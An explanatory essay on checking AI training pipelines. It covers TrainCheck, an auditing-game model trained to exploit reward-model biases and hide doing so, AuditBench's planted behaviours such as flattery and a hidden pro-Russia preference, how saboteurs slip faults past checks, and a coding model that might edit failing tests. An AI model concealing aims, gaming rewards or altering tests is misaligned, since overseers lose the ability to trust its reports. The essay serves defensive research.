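Writing good expected results by hand is slow, so *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool that infers them. TrainCheck records what happens in training programs believed to be correct and looks for rules that always hold, such as "this step changes the model's weights". It then monitors a new run and reports any violation.

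One of the silent errors that motivated TrainCheck occurred while training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that took three and a half months to train on 384 processors. A bug limited the size of updates on only one processor, so copies of the same weights drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for ten days. In a small reproduction, the faulty code first ran in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported the problem in the third.

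TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors, all within one step of the faulty code running. Monitors that tracked loss and accuracy detected two of the 20. By Wilson's formula, TrainCheck's result is compatible with a true detection rate between 70 and 97 percent. The rate for new errors may be lower, because the errors had to be reproducible and six of them came from the study that guided the tool's design. On programs without known bugs, the false positive rate stayed below 2 percent when the tool had learned from five or six examples. TrainCheck also helped to find six previously unknown bugs.

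TrainCheck missed two errors because it doesn't track ordinary numbers or temporary variables. In one, a miscalculated number of steps ended training too early, though each step was correct. In the other, the code that saved the model left out some of its weights.

TrainCheck needs a running program, but a few steps of a trial run are enough, so it can be used before full training. However, it would probably miss most reward defects. A policy that trains on a reversed reward still updates its weights and keeps its copies in agreement, so it breaks no rule of the kind TrainCheck checks. Known pairs are still necessary because they test whether the reward favors the better response.

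### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether people could find a planted defect in a finished model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a model. The first stage trains it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate or for film recommendations. The second stage rewards it for exploiting most of these biases, and the last teaches it to hide that it does so. The model also learns to exploit biases that the second stage left out, which suggests that it has learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

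Three of the four teams that investigated the original model without knowing its objective found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (the 95 percent interval runs from 30 to 95 percent), but the difference in access fits later results. In the replication, prompting techniques that had exposed the objective almost never worked after the model had learned to hide it. Anthropic also built AI agents to carry out the same investigation, and its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a different one of its agents found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

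Only part of this applies to checks made before training. There is no trained policy yet, so techniques that look inside the finished model can't be used. The training data already exist, though, and searching them for documents about reward models could have found the 52 biases before anyone trained on the data. A developer can also score any text directly with the reward model, without going through a policy that has learned to conceal things.

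Catch rates also depend heavily on how the defect was planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four ways each, which produced 56 models. An AI agent then investigated the models with various tools and made ten guesses about each. It succeeded in 51 percent of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training in concealment. It succeeded in 22 percent on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training in concealment. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The agent used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better on both groups.

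The agents also misinterpreted good evidence. One tool's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents mistook this for flattery. A seeded-fault test should therefore score the investigator's conclusion, not whether the evidence appeared somewhere in the output.

### Accidents and sabotage

A catch rate measured on accidental faults doesn't apply to deliberate ones, because a saboteur can choose the fault. Suppose a team plants ten kinds of fault and its checks catch nine. If accidental faults are spread evenly over the ten kinds, the checks will catch 90 percent of them. A saboteur who knows the results will use only the tenth kind, and the checks will catch none of them.

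Repeated attempts help a saboteur too. Even if every attempt independently had a 90 percent chance of being caught, someone who could keep trying without consequences would have a 90 percent chance of getting a fault through within 22 attempts. Work in 2026 showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues cite a report that ByteDance fired an intern for planting malicious code in AI models. To estimate how well its checks would catch sabotage, a team has to let someone who knows the checks try to get past them, and report the result separately from its other tests. Limiting who can change the data and reward code, and recording every change, matters more against sabotage than adding another automatic test.

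### When AI writes the code and the checks

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have started to run training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude autonomously trained models to score better on alignment tests. If the same model writes the reward code and its tests, both can contain the same mistake. For example, a model that treats label 0 as "chosen" when it means "rejected" may write a script that reverses every pair, and then a test that accepts the reversed pairs as correct.

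Tests can miss many more faults when the person who wrote them shares the misunderstandings that caused the faults. Suppose 5 percent of code changes contain a fault and independent tests miss 10 percent of the faults, so 0.5 percent of changes have a fault that gets through. If half of the faults come from a shared misunderstanding, and the tests miss all of those and 10 percent of the rest, then 2.5 percent plus 0.25 percent, or 2.75 percent of changes, have a fault that gets through, more than five times as many.

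Using a second model to write the tests helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and models trained on similar data may make the same ones. A team can measure this by planting faults that the first model has actually made and counting how many the second model's tests catch. It is safer still for people to write the known pairs and their expected order from the labelling instructions, before they see the code. The team should store the pairs and pass marks where the coding model can't edit them, because the model could otherwise make a failing test pass by changing it.
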